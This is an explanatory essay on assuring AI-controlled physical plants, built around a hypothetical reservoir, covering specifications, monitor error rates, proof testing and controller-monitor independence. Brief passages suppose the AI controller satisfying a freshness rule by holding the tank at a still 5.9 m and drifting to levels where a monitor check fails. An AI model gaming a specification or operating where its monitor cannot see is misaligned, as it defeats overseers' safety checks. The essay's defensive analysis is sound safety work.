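*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for systems that combine AI with physical equipment. It proposes that engineers use foundation models (large models trained on broad data, including language models) as "constrained assistants rather than trusted oracles" and leave interventions to a monitor and a verified fallback controller. This is sensible for the reservoir. A language model that prompted an engineer to check why a tank had barely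 emptied since Monday would be very useful. Letting the same model switch the pumps would conflict with CISA's advice against using language models for safety decisions, and the company would have little basis for trusting the result.

### Specifications drafted by foundation models

The same models can help earlier, when engineers write the rules. According to Zheng and colleagues, a model could extract requirements from documents, turn expert knowledge into statements that a computer can check, and point out missing assumptions. They favour contracts, which pair the conditions under which a component should work with the properties its output should have. This pairing resembles W and S. When the conditions don't hold, the component should report "unknown" instead of passing on a confident guess.

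Zheng and colleagues treat these models as assistants that draft specifications but do not validate them. Each draft needs checks that its syntax is correct, its types match, some behaviour can satisfy it, it traces back to a system requirement, and it fits the system's observed behaviour.

Suppose the company's chemist writes "keep the water in the upper tank fresh", and the model turns this into a rule with L as the gauge reading in metres and time in hours:

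□ ◇[0,24] L ≤ 6.0

The gauge must show 6.0 m or less at least once in any 24-hour period. This rule is meant to ensure that the tank takes in fresh water every day when it refills. The formula is well formed and compares metres with metres. A tank can satisfy it unless another rule reserves the lowest 7 m for firefighting, and checking the rules together would reveal that conflict. The rule traces back to the chemist's sentence. It also fits the records from the years before the AI was introduced, when the level fell below 6 m every day.

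The AI can satisfy this rule by holding the tank at a constant 5.9 m, and a draft that does this passes every check on the list. But if the town still draws 100 cubic metres a day, the water stays in the tank for almost 12 days on average and its chlorine settles at about 0.13 milligrams per litre, well below the 0.2 that the chemists want.

Traceability comes closest to testing what the chemist meant, but a link from a formula to a sentence shows only where the formula came from. Somebody still has to judge whether the two mean the same thing. Comparing rules with observed behaviour can even work against the intent. If the records came from the months when the AI held the level at 8 m, a correct rule about freshness would conflict with them, and a hurried engineer might wrongly change the rule to match.

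A more direct test would have a program search for unusual runs that the draft would permit, such as a week at 5.9 m, and ask the chemist whether each is acceptable. She might never have thought to forbid a still tank, but she could reject one when she saw it. The program would also have to show her the flow and the chlorine, because a steady level of 5.9 m looks healthy on its own.

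## Measuring how well a monitor works

A rule that both the chemist and the engineers accept is useful only if the monitor applies it reliably. To measure how reliably the reservoir's flood monitor does this, engineers might test it in a simulation with 200 hazards and 100,000 harmless minutes. The table shows what they would calculate, using invented results.

| Quantity | How to calculate it | Result in the test |
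|---|---|---|
| Missed-detection rate | Hazards on which the monitor did not act, divided by all hazards | 2 of 200, or 1% |
| False-alarm rate | Harmless minutes on which it intervened, divided by all harmless minutes | 100 of 100,000, or 0.1% |
| Detection delay | Time from the start of the hazard to the monitor's action, compared with the time left to act | 3 minutes on average, with 5 available |
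| Coverage | Operating conditions tested, divided by all those the engineers listed | 54 of 72 combinations of season, demand, pump and gauge, or 75% |
| Lost service | Time or output lost to needless interventions | 15 minutes without pumping per false alarm |

A monitor can have a short average delay and still respond too late in some cases. If the gauge sticks at 8.9 m during full pumping, the monitor has 5 minutes to send the stop command. Suppose it takes 7 minutes in one detected case in ten. The average delay could still be 3 minutes, but the tank would overflow in the 7-minute cases, so the engineers should count them as missed detections. The missed-detection rate would then rise from 1% to about 11%.

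Whether an alarm counts as false also depends on how it is judged. Suppose the readings imply a 30% chance of a spill and the monitor stops the pumps, but the town then draws so much water that the tank would not have spilled anyway. The alarm was false if judged by the outcome. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) instead judges alarms by the risk that the readings imply over a set number of steps. With a threshold of 25%, stopping the pumps was correct whatever happened later. This is a fairer test of a monitor that has to act under uncertainty, but it needs a model that estimates the risk accurately.

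### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with a 1% missed-detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate sounds excellent. But the reservoir's AI makes one decision a minute, or 525,600 a year, and hazards are rare. If 5 of those decisions are hazardous, the monitor raises about 5 true alarms a year and 526 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

(0.99 × 5) / (0.99 × 5 + 0.001 × 525,595) ≈ 0.009

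or fewer than 1 in 100. Perfect detection would barely change this, because it would add only 0.05 true alarms a year. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 106,000 harmless decisions.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that the monitor judges correctly, is a particularly poor measure here. This monitor's accuracy is 99.9%, but a useless monitor that never raises an alarm would have an accuracy of 99.999%, because it would misjudge only 5 decisions a year.

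If each false alarm stops the pumps for 15 minutes, the company loses about 131 hours of pumping time a year. That may be tolerable for a tank with plenty of storage, but much less so for a power station. When an alarm only alerts the operator, each false one is a distraction, and an operator who gets more than one a day may stop taking alarms seriously.

The calculation treats every minute separately, but alarms often cluster. A noisy gauge might produce 60 false alarms in one stormy hour, which the operator would experience as a single nuisance. The 5 hazardous decisions might also come from 5 consecutive minutes of the same hazard, and detecting only the last would be too late. Engineers should therefore count episodes as well as minutes.

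### From test results to risk in the plant

Suppose instead that the reservoir has five separate hazards a year. If the monitor misses 1% of them, it misses one every 20 years on average. This assumes that real hazards are as easy to detect as those in the test. More generally, the expected number of missed hazards a year is

f₁m₁ + f₂m₂ + …

where f is how often hazards occur under a particular operating condition and m is the share of them that the monitor misses. Suppose that half of the real hazards occur under conditions the engineers tested, where the monitor misses 1%. The other half occur under conditions they left out, such as a burst main during a heatwave, and there it misses 50%. The total is 2.5 × 0.01 + 2.5 × 0.5, or about 1.3 missed hazards a year. The test result was correct, but it described the easy half of the problem. A coverage of 75% would not have warned anyone, because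 it counts conditions without considering how many hazards occur in each.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) makes the dependence on test data explicit. Its upper limit on the probability of a missed detection has the form

δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

Here δ is the miss rate the engineers aim for, and n is the number of recorded examples they use to set the monitor's threshold. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the faults in those examples differ from the faults in operation. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event in the two settings. With δ at 5% and 99 examples, the limit is 6% if TV is 0 and 26% if TV is 0.2. Collecting more examples of the same kind shrinks only the middle term, and nobody can calculate the last term without knowing what faults the plant will have.

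In a 2026 paper on a safety monitor for control loops, Kaczmarek accounts for several types of error together. According to Al-Eryani, Kaczmarek uses measured rates of missed detections and false alarms, along with the distribution of detection delays, to derive an upper limit on the probability of failure over a fixed period. Al-Eryani considers this the strongest existing guarantee for runtime assurance with an imperfect monitor.

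A much cruder calculation shows why the delays belong in such a bound. If the reservoir has five hazards a year, and the monitor has a 1% chance of missing each one and a 2% chance of acting on it too late, the probability of at least one failure in a year is at most 5 × (0.01 + 0.02), or 15%. Without the delays, the bound would be 5%.

Kaczmarek's bound applies when the monitor's errors are random and engineers can measure how often they occur. But some errors are systematic. The check for a stuck gauge, for instance, fails every time the gauge sticks at 9.2 m during full pumping. If the AI learns to keep the tank near that level, a miss rate that engineers measured at lower levels is no longer accurate for the plant.

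### Hidden faults and failure on demand

A protective device can also fail while idle. The float switch near the top of the tank may corrode in March without anyone noticing until the water reaches it in October. Engineers look for such hidden faults with proof tests, such as lifting the float by hand to see whether the pumps stop. Between tests, the probability that the switch has failed grows.

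Let λ be the rate at which such faults occur and T the time between tests. If the switch works at the start, the probability that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. A flood could start at any time between two tests, so the engineers need the average of λt from 0 to T:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

This is the average probability of failure on demand. With a fault rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), it is 0.0088, so the switch would fail about once in 114 demands. With a test every three years, it is 0.026, or about once in 38. The exact result for three years also rounds to 0.026, so the approximation is good enough here.

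IEC 61508, an international standard for the electronic systems that keep equipment safe, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that have to act no more than once a year, SIL 1 covers average failure probabilities from 0.01 up to 0.1. Both limits are ten times lower at each higher level, so SIL 2 runs from 0.001 to 0.01, and SIL 4 from 0.00001 to 0.0001. The same float switch falls within the SIL 2 range if the company tests it every year and within the SIL 1 range if it tests every three years. To qualify for a level, the whole function, including the valve and the relay, must also meet the standard's requirements for how engineers design, build and check it.

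The average also understates the risk late in the interval between tests. Just before a yearly test, the probability that the switch has failed is λT, or 0.0175, which is twice the average and above the SIL 2 range.

For functions that have to act more than once a year, IEC 61508 instead uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour. That would apply to the flood monitor, which faces five hazards a year. The float switch has to act only when the monitor has failed, which in the optimistic case happens once in 20 years. Multiplying that rate, 0.05 a year, by the switch's 0.0088 chance of failing when needed gives a flood about once in 2,300 years. This holds only if nothing disables the monitor and the switch together.

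The formula counts only faults that occur at random, at a constant rate, and that the proof test reveals. Suppose the test finds 80% of the faults, and the remaining 20% stay hidden until the company replaces the switch after ten years. The average failure probability then rises from 0.0088 to

0.8 × 0.0088 + 0.2 × (2 × 10⁻⁶ × 87,600)/2 ≈ 0.025

which is almost as bad as testing every three years. The formula also leaves out wear in old equipment, the hours when the switch is out of service for testing or repair, and damage from the flood itself, such as debris that jams the float.

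λT/2 also leaves out design mistakes, which is a bigger omission for monitors that run on software. If nobody lowers the 9.3 m threshold after the company installs larger pumps, the monitor can pass a test every week and still stop the pumps too late. Testing twice as often would halve λT/2 without making this failure less likely. Similarly, a neural network doesn't corrode between tests, and its mistakes come from the inputs it receives, so λT/2 can describe the computer it runs on but not the quality of its outputs.

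### How researchers evaluate learned monitors

Engineers need other evidence for a monitor that learns from data. Many researchers have tested whether such monitors can recognise inputs unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs. But the water company wants to know when the AI is wrong, and these tests don't measure that. The AI might handle an unfamiliar heatwave well and make a bad mistake on an ordinary day.

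*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the difference matters. The team used networks that classify small images of objects or house numbers, and created unfamiliar inputs in three ways. Some images showed things outside the categories the network had learned, some were brighter, blurrier or coarser than the originals, and the rest had been altered to fool the network. The team tested two network designs on the resulting 27 collections of images, giving 54 scenarios.

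The team knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect detector that rejected all of those and accepted everything else. It still missed many of the networks' mistakes, because the networks also misclassified some familiar images. Its median detection rate for mistakes was below 93% even in the most favourable scenarios, where the unfamiliar images belonged to new categories, and it was lower for the other types of unfamiliar image.

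The perfect detector also rejected many correct answers. One network classified 94% of the original images correctly, but only 80% after a moderate increase in brightness. A monitor that rejected all the brighter images as unfamiliar would reject four correct answers for every mistake it caught, while one that accepted them all as familiar would miss every mistake among them.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios. The ranking depended on whether the team scored them on detecting unfamiliar inputs or mistakes. The Outside-the-Box monitor detected the largest share of mistakes, but it had no such lead in detecting unfamiliar inputs. An engineer who chose a monitor based on published results for unfamiliar inputs could therefore pick the wrong one.

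A simple version of the Outside-the-Box monitor worked better when it learned only from examples that the network had classified correctly. One of the networks tested got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, and there is no good reason to teach a monitor that these are normal. The average share of mistakes the monitor detected rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of its rejections that were justified stayed at 68%. The improvement was statistically clear but small, and the monitor still missed almost a quarter of the mistakes.

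The 68% precision, meaning the share of rejections that were justified, would not carry over to a plant where mistakes are rare. If a fifth of the test images were mistakes, the monitor's false-alarm rate must have been about 9%. With the same detection and false-alarm rates but only one mistake in every thousand decisions, fewer than 1 in 100 of its rejections would be justified. Published precision figures therefore mean little without the share of mistakes in the test.

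Most of the monitors give each input a score and reject it if the score passes a threshold. Guérin and colleagues set these thresholds to the best values for their data. An engineer cannot do this before the plant starts running, so real performance would probably be worse. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) studies how to choose the threshold. It also defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, regardless of how familiar the input is.

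*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the distinction to aircraft that use cameras to land. It counts a prediction as good if it is acceptably accurate, which suits physical equipment better than a strict division into right and wrong. If the AI predicts a level of 8.02 m and the water reaches 8.00 m, the monitor doesn't need to raise an alarm. An error of 0.3 m might be harmless at 5 m but could cause a flood near the brim. The best test for the reservoir would therefore count the mistakes that lead to a hazard, which is harder than checking labels on images.

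### False-alarm guarantees for continuous checking

A monitor that runs all the time has many chances to be wrong. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm exceeds 50% after 14 checks. A guarantee for a single check is therefore of little use to an operator who has to use the monitor all night.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that limits the probability of a false alarm over a whole run, no matter when someone stops the run. The monitor checks a safety argument based on a danger score. The score is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value never rises from one step to the next. If these three conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is no more than the starting score.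 For example, a tank that starts with a score of 0.02 would have at most a 2% chance of overflowing.

But a computer has learned the score from data, so the last condition may be false in the real plant. The monitor tests it with an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the score will rise. After each step the gambler's money M changes to

M × (1 + λ × the change in B)

In this formula λ is the size of the bet rather than a fault rate. The monitor sets λ before each reading and keeps it at or below 1/B, so the money cannot fall below zero. If the safety argument is valid, no way of betting makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. To keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches 20.

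Suppose the reservoir's score starts at 0.02 and grows by 10% every minute. With the largest bet allowed, the money also grows by 10% a minute and reaches 20 after 32 minutes, when the score is 0.42. If the score starts at 0.1 instead, it passes 1 after 25 minutes, and the tank may be overflowing before the monitor has enough evidence. The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed detections.

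The 5% limit also applies to only one run at a time, so if every night is a separate run, it permits up to 18 false alarms a year on average. The company could divide the 5% over 365 nights, as Cao and colleagues suggest for several runs, but the gambler would then need 7,300 units instead of 20. In the example, reaching that amount would take 94 minutes instead of 32.

In simulations with a valid safety argument and a 5% limit, the highest false-alarm rate from any of 1,000 starting points was 0.9%. The team then tested a system after a change in its surroundings had made the safety argument invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but no run became unsafe. These alarms were correct because the argument had failed, but an operator who only wanted to prevent floods would have found every one needless. Another new monitor, from *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*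 (2026), has a similar guarantee against false alarms across all its readings. Again, only experiments can show how well it detects real problems.

### Fault injection and rare hazards

Since real hazards are rare, engineers often create faults on purpose, in a simulation or on real equipment. This is called fault injection. At the reservoir, they could replay old records with the gauge frozen at various levels, drifting by a millimetre a day, or reporting each reading ten minutes late.

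Cao and colleagues injected six faults into a robot arm controlled by a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The faults either rotated the arm's movement commands by various angles or pushed its hand with a constant force. Each fault was run from ten starting positions on each of three tasks. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of the 180 runs. This fell to 19 when the monitor's alarms were set to stop the arm. The faulty robot completed only 7% of its tasks without the stop and 6% with it, so stopping it lost little useful work.

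Those results required a threshold that was low at the start of each run, which weakened the guarantee. By the team's formula, the limit on false alarms rose from 10% to about 27%, although no run without a fault triggered one. With the standard threshold, the arm left the workspace in 22% of the runs instead of 11%. Many of the remaining failures were fast, which a single detection rate for all six faults would not show. Under the stronger push on one task and the larger rotations on another, the arm could leave the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had collected enough evidence.

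The overall rate also depends on which faults the engineers choose to test. Suppose they freeze the reservoir's gauge at levels spread evenly between 3 m and 9.3 m during full pumping. The check for a stuck gauge works up to 8.9 m, so it succeeds in 94% of the tests. If the AI keeps the reservoir nearly full and a third of real failures happen above 8.9 m, the check succeeds in only 67% of real failures.

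Even a perfect record proves less than people tend to expect. Suppose the monitor has detected all n hazards so far, and its true miss rate is p. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

If a monitor catches all n hazards that occur, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ten years with five hazards a year and no misses give n = 50, so the true miss rate could still be as high as 6%. At that pace, showing that the rate is below 1% would take 300 hazards without a miss, or 60 years, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take 600 years.

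Injected faults provide far more cases, but replaying the same frozen gauge a thousand times is closer to running one test than a thousand. Simulations have a related limitation, since their results are evidence only about the simulation. Cao and colleagues had no false alarms in a million simulated runs of one system with a valid safety argument, which is strong evidence that the false alarm rate in that simulation is below about 3 in a million.

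### Field data from grid protection

Protection systems on power grids disconnect a line or transformer when they detect a fault, and they have to act so often that their operators can count real errors. An error, which the industry calls a misoperation, can be a failure to act, a slow response or a needless disconnection. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, tracks misoperations in each region as a percentage of all protection system operations (ReliabilityFirst, *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment*, 2025).

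In western North America, WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* lists 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations for the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives a rate of nearly 6% in 2024 for the region overseen by MRO, another regional body. That was the region's lowest rate in six years, and Bernhagen expected a similar one for 2025. If the errors are independent, the underlying western rate could be between about 3.2% and 5.5%, so a change of half a percentage point between quarters may be due to chance.

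Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unnecessary disconnections were by far the largest category of reported misoperations. The rate of dangerous failures to act should therefore be much lower than these overall rates, so 4.3% isn't directly comparable with the failure probabilities in IEC 61508. Unnecessary disconnections can still be dangerous on a grid, as the Iberian blackout showed.

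Most misoperations evidently do little harm. NERC found that the North American grid continued to perform reliably in 2025, the American Public Power Association reported. But misoperations played a part in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC reported for 2024, and in 46 of 70 the year before, according to RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs*. The misoperations didn't necessarily cause these events, since a disturbance also gives protective devices more chances to misoperate.

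Grid protection is a mature technology with mostly fixed rules, and engineers routinely investigate its errors, yet a few percent of its operations still go wrong. A new monitor for an AI controller is unlikely to do better from the start. A reservoir with five hazards a year would take more than two centuries to produce as many cases as the western grid did in three months.

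## Independence between the controller and its monitor

The estimate of a flood about once in 2,300 years came from multiplying how often the monitor misses a hazard by the probability that the float switch fails when needed. That multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Statisticians call two events A and B independent if

P(A | B) = P(A) and P(B | A) = P(B)

where P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B has happened. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, used this definition to test whether separately written programs fail independently. For an AI controller and its monitor, it means that learning that the controller has failed should not make a monitor failure more likely. If the monitor is faulty on 1% of all nights, it should also be faulty on 1% of the nights when the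 AI tries to overfill the tank.

Independence means that the controller and its monitor don't share causes of failure. Physical separation, different suppliers and different designs can help achieve this but don't guarantee it. An AI controller and its monitor could run in different buildings, come from different companies and share no code, yet fail together because they read the same faulty level gauge.

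### What a small common cause does

Suppose two protective components each fail once in 100 demands, a demand being an occasion when they have to act. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000 demands. Now suppose that 5% of each component's failures have a cause that disables both. The joint failure rate becomes

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00059

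or 5.9 in 10,000. The first term, the common cause, contributes 5 of the 5.9, and coincidence contributes the rest. Once one component has failed, the probability that the other has failed too is 5.9% instead of 1%.

Adding a third component of the same kind barely helps if the common cause disables that one too. All three would fail together in about 5.0 of every 10,000 demands, compared with 1 in a million if they were fully independent. Halving the share of failures that have a common cause to 2.5% helps more, lowering the rate for two components to 3.5 in 10,000. Money for a third component might be better spent on identifying what the first two have in common.

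If 5% of the monitor's misses at the reservoir have a cause that also disables the float switch, the expected time between floods falls from 2,300 years to about 340. The 5% is an assumption, and the share could be much larger at a plant with a single gauge.

### What the controller and monitor can share

The table gives an invented example from the reservoir for each thing the two might share.

| Shared | How both can fail | Remedy |
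|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The only level gauge sticks at 7 m, so the AI keeps pumping and the monitor finds nothing wrong | A second gauge that works on a different physical principle |
| Power | A blown fuse stops both computers while the pumps run on | Separate supplies, and pumps that stop when the monitor loses power |
| Network | A failed switch blocks stop commands from both | A direct wire from the monitor to the pump relay |
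| Software libraries | Both use a library that discards a fast rise in level as noise | Separate processing of the raw signal |
| Training data | Both learned from three years without a burst main | A monitor based on the physics of the tank, or data from other sites |
| Supplier | One faulty update reaches both on the same day | Different suppliers, or updates on different dates |
| Maintenance staff | A technician calibrates both gauges against the same stretched tape | Different people, tools and dates |
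| Specification | Both use a fill rate that is out of date | A separate derivation of the monitor's rule, starting from the hazard |

Some shared parts are easy to overlook, such as the software that processes sensor readings. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) cites the October 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. A poor algorithm for removing spikes from the readings of the angle at which the wings met the air caused the accident. Sensor processing can be a single point of failure even when everything after it is diverse. A second gauge at the reservoir would add little if the same program cleaned up the readings from both.

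Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three copies of a critical system. Copies protect against a part that wears out at random, but not against a condition that the design cannot withstand. Nuclear plants often base their protection on different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. The water company could likewise combine its level gauge with an inflow meter.

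### One specification behind both

Sharing a specification is worse than sharing a fuse, because no other form of separation can make up for it. Suppose the company hires two teams in different countries, one to program the AI controller's internal limit and one to program the monitor. Both work from the same document, which gives the old pumps' fill rate, and both correctly calculate a threshold of 9.3 m. After the company installs the larger pumps, both programs stop them too late and the tank overflows.

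Separate teams, computers and suppliers make the controller and its monitor less likely to depart from their specification in the same way. This separation does not help when both components follow a specification that is wrong. Better programmers would make both programs more likely to follow it exactly, and therefore to fail together. If the specification is wrong for one demand in 1,000, two programs that follow it exactly will fail together once in 1,000 demands. That is ten times as often as two components that fail independently, each once in 100 demands.

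Writing the specification twice helps only if different people think it through. Knight and Leveson describe an experiment by Kelly and Avizienis that used specifications in three different languages, all written by the same person. In another project, Ramamoorthy and colleagues had two specifications written independently in a formal language and compared them mathematically before any programming started. The comparison can reveal a mistake in one specification, but not a false belief that both writers share.

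The Airbus A340 that ran two of its engines dry had a separate device that measured the fuel levels and could trigger a warning to the crew. But the computer that issued warnings ignored this device unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel-control computer had more sensor data and could estimate the levels more accurately. The same mistaken criterion for a healthy computer therefore disabled both the fuel control and the warning. The investigators recommended that the separate device always be able to trigger a warning.

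Rushby gives another reason why the controller's detailed requirements are a poor source for the monitor's rule. Developers of certified aircraft software test it so thoroughly against those requirements that a monitor would have little left to find. Littlewood and Rushby would instead take the rule from the safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is safe. For the A340, the rule could have described an acceptable distribution of fuel among the tanks. A monitor checking that rule could have raised an alarm quite early in the flight, long before the engines stopped.

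At the reservoir, a team that started from "no water spills onto the road" might require that the tank always have room for the water still to come. Their monitor would then measure the inflow instead of relying on the document. Both teams could still overlook a leaking second inlet, so a separate derivation removes only some of the shared errors.

### Programs written separately

Even with a sound specification, people who work separately may make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this for N-version programming, in which several programs written from one specification run side by side and the system uses the majority result. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. After each program had passed 200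 random test cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 127 inputs on which two or more failed. There were actually 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

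The dependence between two programs could be strong. A program from California failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs overall, but it failed on all 323 inputs where a program from Virginia failed. If it had been used to check the Virginia program, it would have been wrong whenever there was an error to catch.

The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult, and about half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

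Voting still reduced the average failure rate from 0.07% of inputs for a single program to 0.004% for a majority of three, a roughly seventeenfold improvement. But if the programs had failed independently, the improvement calculated from their individual failure rates would have been more than 600-fold. An engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the system's safety.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students criticized the experiment for years. They objected that the programmers were students, the programming method was too casual, 200 acceptance tests were too few and the problem was too small. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. They added that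 the critics had also used students and programs that were small by industrial standards, and that the 200 acceptance tests only screened programs their students had already tested.

The best reply to the critics came from a NASA-led project that repeated the test. The project produced 20 programs with a method close to the one the critics favoured, ran them on 921,000 inputs and again found that the failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson also limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied and did not claim that N-version programming never works.

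Another objection, from the critic Mark Joseph, carries more weight for a reservoir than it did in the original dispute. He argued that a majority vote produces a wrong result only if several programs make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no result has also failed. That is true for an aircraft that has to keep flying, but a plant with a safe state can stop when its programs disagree, so two programs that fail together would still protect it if their answers differ. Swedish railways used two programs this way around Gothenburg, where signals turned red when the programs disagreed.

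Experiments cannot prove independence for very reliable components, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two components each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 100 million demands on average. With five hazards a year at the reservoir, one joint failure would be expected every 20 million years.

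Developing two programs separately does not ensure that they fail independently, because some demands are harder than others for any program. Suppose two programs never fail on 90% of demands and each fails on 10% of the rest, such as nights with a burst main during a heatwave. Each then fails on 1% of all demands. Even if their failures on the hard demands are independent, both programs fail on 1% of those, which is 10 in 10,000 demands overall. Multiplying their overall failure rates would predict 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Rushby write the joint rate as the product of the two failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the same demands are difficult for both programs and which engineers rarely know.

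### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance when one of the two components is very simple. Their work grew out of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary channel is hard-wired and does much less, so engineers might reasonably believe, though not with certainty, that its design has no faults.

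A is the complex channel and B is the simple one. pA is the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. pB is the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. pB is different from B's failure rate. A pB of 1% means roughly that, if engineers built 100 such channels by the same methods, one would contain a dangerous fault and the other 99 would never fail.

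A demand can turn out in four ways:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A works | Safe | Safe |
| A fails | Safe | Count as a failure |

The last cell is deliberately pessimistic, because an imperfect B might still work on that demand. But it means that only the probability of this one cell matters. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it contains no information about whether A will fail on tonight's demand. If pA and pB are known, the two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

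P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. It doesn't matter which demands are difficult, because a perfect B handles all of them.

The result assumes that either channel can bring the plant to a safe state by itself and that the two share almost no machinery. It also assumes that the safety properties are the right ones, since a channel that perfectly enforces the wrong threshold doesn't count as perfect. Littlewood and Rushby leave out random hardware faults, which they consider better understood and easy to add.

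In practice, nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and here dependence can return. If A fails a test, the assessors may start to doubt that anybody understood the requirements, and so lose confidence in B as well. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a separate term, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels. The limit on the probability of failure becomes

C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

where pA and pB are now the assessors' estimates in the absence of a common fault. With C at 1 in 100,000 and the other two values as before, the result is about 2 in 100,000. If assessors could improve both pA and pB to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C. British guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends that assessors not claim a common-cause probability below that value.

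*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) treats these doubts differently. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that pB is too, can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. The remaining 15% of doubt is large for a nuclear reactor or a town's water supply.

An AI controller is not quite like channel A at Sizewell, because it runs the plant continuously instead of waiting for a demand. For this arrangement, Littlewood and Rushby limit the rate of undetected failures to

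M + F × pB

where F is how often the controller fails and M is the rate of failures due to mechanisms that it shares with the monitor. If the reservoir's AI causes five hazards a year and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, F × pB is 0.005 a year, or one undetected hazard in 200 years. If a shared gauge fails dangerously once in 50 years, M adds 0.02 and the total rises to one in 40 years. A separate gauge would then do far more for the town than a further proof of the monitor's code. The plant also needs something that responds correctly to the alarm, such as the fallback controller.

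### Whether a learned monitor qualifies

A monitor that compares a gauge reading with 9.3 m can be a serious candidate for B, because engineers can inspect every line, prove that the program sends the stop command whenever it should, and test it. A neural network that learned to recognise dangerous situations is usually a poor candidate. Littlewood and Rushby consider the claim of perfection lost after a single relevant failure in testing, and require engineers to replace the channel entirely. The learned monitors that Guérin and colleagues tested missed a substantial share of mistakes, so their pB is 1 and the limit pA × pB is pA, the same as without a monitor.

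A learned monitor may still detect many failures, but engineers have to measure how often it works when the controller fails, so they must account for the covariance again. A small network could qualify in principle if engineers could state exactly what it must do and prove that it always does so, but a task such as "recognise an unusual night" can't be stated that exactly. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, but a monitor that misses several hazards in 100 is far from that too.

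The company would make better use of machine learning at the reservoir by letting a neural network suggest when to stop the pumps early, while a simple monitor with its own gauge enforces the final 9.3 m limit. In its safety calculation, the company would claim credit only for the monitor.

### The price in needless interventions

Two monitors that can each stop the plant will miss fewer hazards than one, but they will also stop it more often without cause. If the company adds a second monitor with the same 0.1% false-alarm rate as the first, and their false alarms are independent, the total rises from about 526 a year to about 1,050. Requiring both monitors to agree would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the system would then fail to respond to a hazard if either monitor missed it. If each monitor independently misses 1% of hazards, the system would fail to respond to almost 2% of them.

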